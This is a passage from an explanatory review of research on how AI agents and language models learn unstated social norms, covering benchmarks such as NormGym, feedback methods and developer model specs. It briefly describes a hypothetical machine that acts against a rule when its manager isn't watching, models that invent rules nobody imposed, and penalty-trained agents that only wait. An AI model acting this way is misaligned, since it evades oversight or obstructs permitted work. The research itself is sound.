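Even an ideal learner can't always reduce ε to zero. If the only way to discover a rule is to be punished for breaking it, the learner has to break it at least once.

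Competence in this sense doesn't guarantee good conduct. A machine at the firm might notice that the account manager never reads her mail on Saturdays, and write to clients then. It would be competent, because it avoids sanctions, but not compliant. Compliance needs a separate measure, such as how often an agent does things the group would condemn if it knew about them. A test that punishes every breach, such as NormGym, can't distinguish competence from compliance.

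### From faces to clicks

To detect a sanction, a machine first has to interpret people's reactions. Early systems made this easier by asking people to teach, for example by clicking a button or making faces at the machine. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead used the reactions of people who had not been asked to teach.

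Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi follow a deliberately imperfect route. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care. The researchers told them only that they were recording reactions for research. Because the researchers knew what each event was worth, they could train a neural network to predict that value from the viewer's facial expressions and head movements around the same moment. The network received no information about the taxi, so it could in principle interpret reactions to a different task.

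Six of the researchers also tried the task themselves, watching the recorded faces next to a disguised version of the game and ranking the three kinds of object by value. They scored 0.21 on average, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, which means they ordered about 60% of pairs correctly. The best scored 0.57, or about 78% of pairs, and one did worse than chance. Only the best score was significantly above chance after correcting for the number of tests.

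The trained network could rank the events from recorded reactions, and live reactions helped a taxi agent improve its driving. As a proof of concept, Cui and colleagues also used the network to evaluate a robot that sorted drinks cans. They say the task is hard partly because a smile can express satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. People also react late or in anticipation, and some expressions last less than half a second.

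The method has two more drawbacks for learning norms. It needs a training task in which somebody already knows the value of every event, and nobody has a list of those values for an office. It also reduces each reaction to one scale from bad to good, so nothing in the taxi task trains a network to distinguish anger from sadness, although only anger implies blame.

Several later projects keep the idea but use other signals. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simulated robot arm that learned to move objects around obstacles from rewards decoded from people's brain signals. The arm did much better than one given only sparse rewards, and about as well as one given a detailed reward. This method would be hard to use at work, because few employees would agree to have their brain signals recorded there.

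Chatbot companies have a cheaper source of feedback in their users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used the "Love" reactions that people can give to answers from Meta's chatbot. A model learned from a million examples to predict whether an answer would get one. In these examples, an answer without a reaction counted as a zero. The prediction became part of the reward for training the chatbot, along with the scores from two other reward models for helpfulness and safety.

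That is risky, because people may like an answer without reacting to it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) therefore separates the preference from the act of reacting. If someone can show approval by copying an answer, the model is

copied = liked × acted,

where each term is 0 or 1. Suppose 60% of readers like an answer, and one in ten of those copies it. Among readers who didn't copy it, 57% still liked it, so a system that took their silence for dislike would usually be wrong. The system would need to estimate how likely each person was to react at all. At the firm, silence about an early message means little if the account manager was on a plane.

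Mouse and eye movements could supply some of the feedback that people don't give. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses them to help judge a language model's answers. But its reward model requires the movements as an input, so people have to read new answers in every round of training. The model trained on "Love" reactions can score a new answer without anyone reading it.

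These signals mainly show what one person likes. To learn a norm, the machine also needs evidence of whether other people would react the same way, and whether they would react that way to anyone who acted the same way.

### Arbitrary norms as practice

People can learn from sanctions only if others in the group impose them fairly reliably. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) studied how a group might learn both to punish and to comply.

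In their simulation, eight agents move around a grid and eat berries worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a berry of that colour, every further berry is worth only 1 point to that agent. The agents learn by trial and error, so the delay makes it very hard for them to connect the loss with the poisonous berry. Without a rule, they never learned to avoid the poison.

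In a second condition, eating the poisonous berry breaks a taboo. The offender changes colour, which the others can see but the offender can't. Any agent can fire a "punishing beam" at another; the shooter then loses 20 points and the target loses 35. If the target has broken a taboo, the shooter receives those 35 points, a net gain of 15. A punished offender loses as many points at once as it would lose to the poison from eating about 12 berries, and it has a much better chance of learning why it lost them.

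The third condition adds an arbitrary norm, a taboo on a harmless berry. Agents with two taboos spent less time poisoned than agents with one. In the middle of training, their group also earned more overall, even though agents had to give up good food and each justified punishment lowered the group's combined score by 20 points. This advantage in earnings didn't last.

Köster and colleagues attribute the result to practice at punishing. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever taboo was broken, so a second taboo gives agents more chances to learn it. Punishment then becomes quicker and more certain, which makes it easier to learn what to avoid. Consistent with this, across 15 separately trained groups with one taboo, the groups that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With two taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.5) and just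 short of statistical significance.

The simulation doesn't show how arbitrary norms arise, because the researchers built in both the taboos and the reward for enforcing them. Its agents also start with no idea of what a rule is. Earlier work that Köster and colleagues discuss suggests that arbitrary norms help agents estimate whether enough others are willing to punish violations, a benefit that may apply more readily to an office. A newcomer who sees colleagues correct each other over blank lines in a letter learns, at no risk to any client, that people at the firm enforce their rules.

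She also has to learn how they enforce norms. A quiet word may be normal at one firm and a public rebuke at another. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls rules about enforcement metanorms. Metanorms vary greatly between societies. The study examines whether people who watch others punish some violations can work out a general rule and apply it to new violations.

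Arbitrary norms are also useful for testing machines. A language model that queues properly in a simulated café may just be repeating what it learned from text. If it queues in a zigzag because everybody in that café does, it must have learned the norm there. But many real norms have a purpose, and a newcomer who guesses it can predict the exceptions. Arbitrary norms have no purpose to guess, so tests that use them may understate how well a model would do at a real firm.

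### Hidden norms in a café

NormGym's 50 arbitrary norms fall into four families. Access norms restrict where agents may go, such as which door they must leave by. Procedure norms restrict how or when they may move, such as only on even-numbered turns. Coordination norms set the shape of a queue, and allocation norms determine who may use which seats or doors.

The newcomer spends its 200 learning steps in a café, where at least one other agent breaks the norm. A red cross marks an offender. After each step, the newcomer writes down its current belief about the norm. It can't revise this belief in the test episodes that follow. The newcomer earns 10 points for reaching each of its two goals and loses 20 for each violation, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole task. The direct route always breaks the norm, so an agent that ignores norms always fails.

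Li and colleagues also report success, meaning a finished task without a violation, for each family. The rates in the café were, in per cent:

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
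| Best human attempts | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

The task itself was easy for the best models. Claude Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals when violations didn't count. Its success rate held up at 51.3% in places it hadn't seen before, such as a library or a bank. Four smaller models succeeded in at most 3.3% of the café episodes.

Li and colleagues also trained simpler agents by trial and error for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties, these agents almost always finished the task and usually broke the norm. With penalties, they chose to wait on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they only waited. An office assistant trained mainly on reprimands might similarly learn never to write to a client.

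The human figure counts only the best attempt at each of 25 randomly chosen norms. Fifty people tried two norms each, an average of four attempts per norm. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 41% would be enough for at least one of four attempts to succeed 88% of the time. The average participant may therefore have done no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Li and colleagues wanted only to show that people can solve the tasks, and the figure does show that.

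The participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both others' experience and their own. The models, by contrast, improved their beliefs most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliance. Their beliefs improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, although the newcomers kept breaking norms and being sanctioned.

How the models received the evidence may partly explain this. According to the paper's appendix, the prompts described the newcomer's own sanctions in text but showed other agents' sanctions as crosses in a picture. The memory of the last ten steps also noted whether the newcomer had been sanctioned. A fairer comparison would present both kinds of sanction in the same form. The difference in presentation wouldn't explain why the models ignored compliance, however, since they could see where the others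 moved.

The models also inferred too many rules. Claude Opus 5 often finished with four or more, and nobody had imposed 43% of the rules it stated. In one case, it correctly inferred that the queue bent to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to keep out of. Some of these invented rules do no harm in a test that only counts violations, but a colleague who follows imaginary rules can be a nuisance.

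Li and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-VL-4B on 33 norms and tested it on 17 others from the same families. The training consisted of short exercises on past episodes, such as choosing a permitted action or judging whether another agent's move broke the norm. The model improved a lot on these exercises. For example, its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53% to 80%, where guessing would give 50%. But in the full test, its success rate stayed at zero after practice at judging alone, and reached 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes) only after practice at both judging and acting. The exercises gave the model a history from which it could infer the norm, whereas in the café it had to build up its own belief over 200 steps. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

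### Silence in a debate

The sanctions in *Reading the Room* carry much less information than a red cross. Two agents discuss difficult exam questions and follow one of 48 synthetic norms, such as ending every message with the made-up word "klomble". When a newcomer's message breaks the norm, they reply "No response." The newcomer then loses access to their reasoning, which would have helped it answer the question. Over 50 questions, the newcomer moves from mostly watching to mostly taking part.

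The newcomer, a small model called Gemma 3 4B, did not learn the norm from a record of its last ten debates. Even Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, largely failed in the same set-up. The instructions told the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others avoided it, but didn't mention a norm. The models may therefore have failed at the detection stage, by not recognising silence as a sanction.

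The researchers then added a separate module that edited the newcomer's messages before it sent them. They tried four kinds:

- Direct Edit rewrites a message to match the patterns in earlier conversations, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit looks at conversations in which the others followed the norm, states the norm in a sentence or two and applies it.
- Contrastive also looks at the newcomer's rejected messages and searches for what they lack.
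- Theory of Mind keeps track of what the newcomer believes and what each of the others seems to believe and enforce, and revises its guess after every debate.

The modules ran on other models, so the newcomer's small size doesn't by itself explain their mistakes. Direct Edit was the most reliable, and its messages followed the norm about 61% of the time. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three models the paper compares in detail, but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. A more elaborate version of Theory of Mind, which also guessed what the others thought of the newcomer, made hardly any difference in a test on six norms.

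These figures depend partly on how well the models can write what a norm requires. Modules followed norms that required one small insertion, such as a symbol, 61% of the time, but norms that required an exact count only 17% of the time. When the norm was to begin messages with a particular word, Direct Edit with Qwen3 8B did so 62% of the time for "gramblix" but only 1.6% of the time for "zorbax", although the two rules are equally simple. The scores in *Reading the Room* combine learning a norm with carrying it out, whereas NormGym separates them by including a condition in which the model is told the norm.

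The modules that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most of the other agents' unenforced quirks. Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which use sanctions as a signal, copied somewhat fewer but still made serious mistakes. In one debate where the norm was to include a star, Contrastive inferred that every message had to contain "velmish", which was only a quirk.

Copying everything is sensible when it has no downside. If any of four features might be the one that counts, a message with all four is sure to get an answer. Copying everything is no longer sensible when a sonnet uses up most of a 200-word limit, but the modules did it even though they had information about the limit. *Reading the Room* contrasts this with children, who copy less when copying has a downside. The contrast is slightly overstated, because children in some experiments kept copying even when it could lose them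 a race.

A learner could find the norm by experiment. If there are four candidate features and the group always enforces its norm, two messages would be enough. The learner includes two of the features in the first message, sees whether the group answers, and then tests one feature from the pair that must contain the norm. None of the four modules chose its experiments this way. *Reading the Room* suggests that future designs should evaluate whether the group would have rejected a message without a given feature.

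### Why the two tests disagree about copying

In a small test of irrelevant behaviour, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had been perfect and gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as pausing after every step or always leaving by the same door. The model stayed perfect on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. Its success fell on the other two, which banned a particular door. In one of these, it interpreted the pauses as a sign of queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door.

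The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. *Reading the Room* records every quirk that a newcomer copies, while NormGym records whether a model finished the task without a violation. Pausing after every step isn't a violation, so a model that copied the pauses could still have scored 100% if it finished within 100 steps. Li and colleagues also chose norms that the model had already mastered, which made confusion less likely.

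The two tests also gave different feedback. In NormGym, a red cross appears on one agent straight after one move, so only a few features of that move could have caused it. In *Reading the Room*, "no response" applies to a whole message, so the cause could be its wording, symbols, length or layout. However, *Reading the Room* offered a clue that NormGym's test didn't, because its quirks belonged to individual agents. A learner could rule out any quirk that one member of the group lacked. In NormGym, all the other agents shared the extra habit, as they would share a norm, so a learner couldn't rule it out this way.

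The models had different instructions as well. Direct Edit was told to make a message consistent with the communication patterns in the transcripts, so copying the quirks followed its instructions. This can't explain the copying by Contrastive and Theory of Mind, which were told to find the simplest rule that separates accepted from rejected messages or the group's messages from the newcomer's. Model capability may explain more of it, since GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the models that ran the modules. But Gemma 4 31B followed norms best among those models, and better norm-following went with more copying, so a stronger model wouldn't necessarily copy less.

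The largest factor is probably that the two tests count different things, because Claude Opus 5 invented rules in NormGym even without planted habits. Running GPT-5.6 Sol in the debates and counting how often newcomers in the café copy the pauses would show how much of the disagreement remains.

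## What language models learn from text, examples and corrections

Tests with arbitrary norms, such as NormGym, are designed to exclude the norms that a language model has already learned from text. The model learns most of those norms in pretraining, when developers train it to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous body of human writing.

During training, a language model might have to predict the last word of this sentence from a story, "He wrote to the client behind her back, and when she found out she was furious." If the model gives "furious" a probability p, its loss on that word is −ln p, which is about 3.9 when p is 2% and 1.2 when p is 30%. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce this loss. Across millions of stories, emails and complaints, a model predicts better if its weights reflect what makes people angry and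 with whom, so it can learn these norms without anyone listing them.

However, writing is a skewed record of how people behave, because people write about the colleague who went behind somebody's back but hardly ever about the many more who didn't.

Developers then train the model further. They usually start with demonstrations, answers that people have written to typical requests, and the model learns to predict those too. Next, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers so that

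P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

This is the noisy-choice formula for two options, with β set to 1. Finally, the language model learns to write answers that score highly. A pretrained model can continue a rude email as readily as a polite one, and this later training makes politeness its default. The people who compare answers pass on norms, often without stating them. If they keep choosing replies that don't promise a delivery date, the model learns to be careful with promises.

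### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models know everyday norms. The researchers combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing or spitting, with 15 situations, such as a bus or a job interview, to get 555 scenarios. In an earlier survey, 555 people in the United States had each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average rating for each scenario, then averaged its answers.

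GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the group's average by a mean of 0.68 points, and none of the 555 participants came as close. The participants could answer only in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of them. With the same rounding, Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0% of participants, GPT-5 97.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 98.7%.

The comparison favours the models, because the participants gave their own opinions rather than predicting other people's. Someone who disapproves of reading in church counts as inaccurate for saying so, even if she knows that people on the whole don't mind it. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* dealt with this by asking 320 people to predict the ratings too. Six language models still clearly did better than the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if every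 behaviour were either right or wrong.

The models tended to make the same mistakes. This table shows how far their estimates were above or below people's average rating in five of the scenarios that GPT-4.5 found hardest:

| | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
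| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.39 | +2.46 | +2.89 | +1.46 | +1.96 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest some reasons, which they call speculative. "Mumble" is usually a criticism, but mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Films and novels show couples kissing in cinemas but seldom show the people sitting behind them. The models may also have interpreted reading in church as reading a novel, while the participants thought of hymns.

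Shared mistakes limit what anyone can gain by consulting several models. If every estimate has a typical error σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation ρ, the average of n estimates has a typical error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The correlations between the four models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with a mean of about 0.49. By a rough calculation from that mean, averaging four such models reduces the error by 21%, and averaging any number of them can't reduce it by more than 30%. Averaging four people whose errors were independent would halve the error. In practice, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* found that combining models helped little, combining people helped a great deal, and mixtures of people and models did best. For an office norm that a model can't estimate confidently, a few colleagues' judgments would therefore be more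 useful than those of a few other models.

### Ninety societies

Both of these studies are about American norms. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) instead used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 to 2.5. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario.

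Within a society, the models' estimates followed the survey closely, with average correlations between 0.83 and 0.87. But a model can achieve that by reproducing only the views that people share nearly everywhere. Eriksson and colleagues therefore also compared the societies with each other, one scenario at a time. The models' estimated differences were less than half as large as the real ones, and the models often put societies in the wrong order. The average correlation across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33, so for a typical scenario the estimates accounted for roughly 5% to 11% of the variation between societies.

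The comparison with individuals also differed from the American results. Averaged over the 90 societies, GPT-5.4 was closer to the survey average than 46% of respondents, and Claude Opus 4.6, which did best, was closer than 82%. In some societies the models did better than very few respondents. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the American ones because the scenarios and the scale were different. All four models also judged behaviour more strictly than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average, which lowered their scores.

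Models may be less accurate about some societies because less text comes from them. UMass Amherst (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o estimated people's moral concerns more accurately for Western nations. Eriksson and colleagues found that models made smaller errors for more developed societies. The models were also much better at telling societies apart on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar.

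But the study didn't measure how much text from each society the models were trained on, and some of its results suggest other explanations. More developed societies also tended to have more typical norms, and once the researchers took this and the spread of each society's ratings into account, most or all of the link with development disappeared. Asking in the local language helped only modestly. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models could reproduce the differences between the two countries in either English or Arabic. The questions may also have failed to elicit everything the models had learned.

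When the researchers named no society, three of the four models' answers were closest to their own estimates for the United States, and Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its estimates for Australia. An assistant that isn't told where a firm is will probably assume something like an American office. That assumption may differ from real American norms, because in the survey between 3 and 23 other societies were closer to the models' answers than the United States was.

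Norms also change, and old text stays in the training data. For 26 of the societies, Eriksson and colleagues had comparable ratings from about 20 years earlier, and they asked the models to estimate both sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction of change right for 65% of scenarios, and the other three models for between 46% and 52%. Guessing that every behaviour had become more acceptable would have scored 56%.

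Most of the survey's respondents were students, and none of the samples was nationally representative. These weaknesses probably don't explain the poor results, because asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised its average correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

### Stating a norm and acting on it

All these studies ask a model what people think, which is different from asking it to act accordingly. In the café tests, a small model learned to judge other agents' moves but never succeeded at the task, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes failed even when the researchers told it the norm. Some of these failures may come from poor planning rather than from ignoring the norm. The café norms were also arbitrary, so the tests don't show how large the gap between judging and acting is for ordinary norms. For this reason, researchers have also tested agents in simulated firms.

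A model may also have to decide whether a norm should give way. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea give the example of a visitor in Japan who would rather keep her shoes on in her host's home. They test whether models recommend the cultural norm or the personal preference. The country or context made a difference of 7.8 percentage points to the models' choices, while the person's age made a difference of 1.0 point on average and gender 0.7. The models' advice therefore varied with the setting, but this doesn't show that it varied in the way people there would want.

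### Norms as patterns

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people pursue goals and tries to infer them. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people mostly act by a simpler process, completing patterns much as a language model completes a text. The theory is about humans, but because it models the mind as a language model, it also suggests how a machine could follow norms without a reward function for them.

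In the theory, a person notices something, recalls relevant memories and answers a series of questions. What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does someone like me do here? Each answer becomes part of the context for the next, and the last one is the action. In simplified notation,

action ~ p(· | observation, memories, earlier answers),

where p is a pattern-completion network that has absorbed the person's culture, and ~ means that the action is drawn from the probabilities p gives. When a client's question arrives, the newcomer at the firm takes herself to be a junior employee in an office where juniors wait, and she waits. She doesn't need to value consistent answers, or to compare the cost of waiting with its benefits. Leibo and colleagues don't deny that people sometimes weigh costs and benefits, but they treat this as one more learned pattern, which people use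 where their culture considers it appropriate.

The theory defines its main terms by what would change a person's behaviour:

- A convention is a pattern that people reproduce because of precedent. Imagine replacing a fraction f of the newcomer's memories of colleagues waiting with memories of colleagues writing at once. If she becomes more likely to write as f grows, she is sensitive to the convention. An employee who is merely slow would go on as before.
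- A sanction is social information that reverses which of two actions is more likely. Before the account manager's frown, writing was the more probable action, and afterwards waiting is. A bystander who sees or hears about the frown can learn from it too.
- Behaviour is normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it, or discourages the alternative, among people who are mostly strangers to each other.

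By this definition the firm's rule is at best a borderline case, because a dozen colleagues are not strangers. The earlier version of the theory, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), treats friends and family separately and explains what is appropriate between them by the history of each relationship. An office has elements of both cases, since the rule applies to whoever holds the job, but how sharply the account manager reacts may depend on who broke it.

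Leibo and colleagues also distinguish norms that people can put into words, such as laws, from norms they can't, such as how far apart to stand in a conversation. They call only the second kind "implicit", so an easily stated rule that nobody has told the newcomer wouldn't count. A norm in words starts out in memory and affects behavior only when a person recalls it. After enough repetition, it becomes part of the network itself, and the person follows it without thinking. This resembles the difference between putting a rule in a language model's prompt and changing the model's weights.

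They argue that when the two conflict, people usually follow the norm in the network. People can talk themselves out of a stated duty, for instance by noting that richer people don't donate either, but they need repetition to change a habit they can't put into words. Language models partly support this, since training a behaviour into the weights tends to be more reliable than asking for it in a prompt. The argument would also explain why a model might state a firm's rule correctly and then write the kind of email that is common in its training data instead. But prompts often do work, since GPT-5.6 Sol usually followed the café norms once it was told them.

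One argument for the theory is that its rivals depend on numbers nobody can observe. A rational-choice model has to specify how much each person gains from every outcome, and small changes to these figures can reverse its predictions. Leibo and colleagues say their account explains the same facts with fewer assumptions, but this is debatable because p contains nearly everything a person has learned from her culture. A network that can complete any pattern can also be made to fit almost any behaviour after the fact, so the theory needs to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

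The experiments with hidden norms partly test the theory. A learner that reproduces precedent should copy harmless quirks along with real norms, and the newcomers in *Reading the Room* did so. It should also learn from watching other people comply, since that is precedent too, but the models in NormGym learned almost nothing from it. The chatbots in these tests also differ from the learner the theory describes, because most had been trained with reward scores as well as pretraining.

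### Learning what one person wants

No amount of general text contains the supervisor's wishes about today's reply. He could describe them, but people are not very good at this. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) introduced DITTO, which learns from a handful of examples instead. It works in four steps:

1. The person writes a few examples of what she wants.
2. The model trains on them in the ordinary way.
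3. The model writes its own answers to the same requests, and the method assumes that the person prefers each of her examples to any of these.
4. The model trains on these comparisons, and the last two steps repeat.

If the supervisor writes four emails and the model produces ten attempts at each, the method gets 40 comparisons from one short sitting. But all the information in them about his wishes comes from the same four emails, so they are not independent evidence.

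In the user study, participants chose email tasks such as asking an adviser for feedback, and later judged what each method wrote for tasks it had not trained on. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, ordinary training on the examples won 55.5%, and putting the examples in the prompt won 51.6%. Prompting with instructions that participants wrote and could repeatedly revise won 46.9%. With neither examples nor participants' instructions, the model won 27.3%. Examples conveyed at least as much as the participants could put into words, but the study measured which emails they liked, not whether the emails respected any hidden limits. If four emails don't mention a price, the supervisor may forbid quoting prices, or nobody may have asked for one.

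An edit is more specific. If the supervisor deletes a price from the machine's draft, the deletion shows exactly what he objected to. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) introduced PRELUDE, a framework in which an agent writes a draft, the user edits it, and the agent tries to infer the preference behind the edits so that later drafts need fewer edits. Its algorithm, CIPHER, has a language model describe the preference in words and stores the description with the situation it came from. For a new request, it looks up similar situations and uses the preferences stored with them to write the draft. The user can read and correct the descriptions, which is much harder with a change to the model's weights.

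CIPHER outperformed the methods it was compared with on two tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user. Simulated users can edit every draft conscientiously, while a real supervisor in a hurry lets a clumsy sentence pass and fixes only what would embarrass him, so an unedited sentence is weak evidence that he likes it.

People can also correct a machine in conversation, for example by writing "don't mention prices". This is quicker than editing, but it doesn't make clear how widely the correction applies. In an example from Leibo and colleagues, Alice is less likely to eat an apple if she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it, or if she remembers that eating apples is forbidden. Bob's request affects only this apple, while the prohibition comes to mind whenever there are apples around. "Don't mention prices" could likewise be a request about one case or a general rule. A correction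 in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, also has no effect on later conversations unless the system stores it.

A machine can work out when to ask. Say it is 60% sure that the supervisor wanted prices left out for all clients, and a new client wants a quotation. Suppose leaving the price out unnecessarily does 1 unit of harm, quoting it against his wishes does 5, and trying his patience with a question does 0.2. The expected harm is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 from leaving the price out and 0.6 × 5 = 3 from quoting it, so the machine should ask. Once it is more than 80% sure that he meant all clients, it should leave prices out without asking.

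### Writing out the principles behind choices

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) works in the other direction, starting with people's choices between pairs of answers and looking for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to make the same choices. It scores a list by the percentage of pairs on which a model following it chooses the same answer as the people did.

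The algorithm first has a language model propose principles that could explain the choices, such as "select the response that is more concise". It then clusters similar principles, keeps one from each cluster, tests how well each predicts the choices, and discards those that predict poorly. The remaining principles form a constitution that people can read and edit. Constitutions derived from the choices of one group of people transferred poorly to another group, so they seem to capture something about the people who chose.

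A constitution can predict choices well and still give the wrong reason for them. Imagine that the supervisor compares 20 pairs of drafts and takes the shorter one 17 times, so "select the shorter draft" matches 85% of his choices. In the other three pairs, only the shorter draft quoted a price. He always rejects a draft with a price if the other has none, and prefers the shorter draft only when prices don't decide the matter. A constitution that put the principle about prices first and the one about length second would match all 20 choices. With length first, it would get three pairs wrong, and those are the ones he cares about most. A list of principles, like a list of norms, is of limited use without their relative strength.

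*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a refinement step that could help here. A language model receives comparisons that a principle gets wrong, along with some it gets right, and adds conditions or exceptions to the principle that are meant to fix the errors without changing the correct results. For example, it might change "select the shorter draft" to "select the shorter draft, unless only that draft quotes a price".

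A more direct remedy is to ask people for their reasons. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) used stated reasons as well as choices to write a constitution, which participants compared with one from inverse constitutional AI. Forty preferred to have AI governed by the new constitution, ten preferred the other and one had no preference. On moral grounding, 43 preferred the new constitution and two the other, with six ties. When participants explained their preferences, they mentioned factual accuracy most often. But people's stated reasons may leave out their tacit ones, as when an annotator can tell that a reply sounds wrong but can't say why.

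*Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to supply the missing reasons. For each choice, the model simulates a debate in which several personas offer competing explanations of why someone might prefer one answer to the other. The method turns these explanations into principles, which a language model or a decision tree then uses to predict further choices. On two collections of judgements about creative work, the method predicted people's preferences better on average than earlier methods based on principles, and better than prompting a model to deliberate.

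Creative writing is a sensible place to try this, because readers weigh originality, style and plot against each other, and a single explanation would miss most of that. The personas' explanations widen the range of reasons the method considers, and might have turned up the one about prices, but they are guesses. Nobody asked the people who made the choices whether any of the reasons was theirs. Language models also judged the resulting constitutions and preferred them to the alternatives, but the people whose choices the constitutions describe might not agree.

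### How developers tell models to read unstated wishes

Developers also write down how they want a model to handle what a request leaves out. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. If a business that uses Claude gives it an odd but harmless restriction without a reason, such as not contacting clients before noon, Anthropic wants Claude to generally assume that the restriction has a legitimate purpose, as a new employee would.

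OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document in October 2026, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Faithfulness to human intent is now the foundation, ahead of four other values. Models should serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and should ordinarily take instructions as the clearest signal of what that is. An instruction is therefore evidence of what somebody wants, and other evidence can sometimes outweigh it. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement in situations that instructions don't cover.

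At five o'clock, when the account manager still hasn't answered and the supervisor has said to reply to the client today, a model that knew the firm's rule would probably do the same thing under either document. It would contact the account manager with a draft, as a sensible newcomer would. The documents differ mainly in emphasis. Anthropic has the model look for unstated standards alongside the instruction from the start, while OpenAI has it start from the instruction and depart from it only for a reason. Anthropic's approach should catch more of the limits that people forget to mention, but OpenAI's should produce fewer unwelcome surprises when a model guesses badly about what somebody meant. Which works better depends on how good the model's guesses are, and in *Implicit Intelligence* even the best model missed the hidden constraint more often than not.

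Neither document can include the firm's rule, so a model has to learn it from the firm or from the person giving the instruction. The documents also don't guarantee how a model will behave. Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude and uses it in training, but acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter as well as what they are. That might help when an instruction's purpose is clear but its wording doesn't fit the case, such as an order to wait for an account manager who has left the firm.

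## AI agents and unwritten rules in organisations

Boston Consulting Group, among others, argued in 2026 that employees absorb a firm's culture through experience, while AI agents need it written down. This is a consultancy's position rather than a research finding, and it could be wrong in two ways. Agents might pick up some norms without a document, as the best model did with about half of the hidden norms in NormGym. A document might also not be enough, because agents overlook the relevant rule or break it to get a job done. Tests of agents in simulated firms mostly address this second possibility.

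Such tests are still rare. In *Harder Than the Task*, Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026) call a task technically difficult if it is hard even for someone who has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act. They call it organisationally difficult if the person depends on others for any of these. In their example, an HR employee must work out the service dates of some staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the handbook, the merger agreement and an outside consultant may disagree, and some of the information may be confidential.

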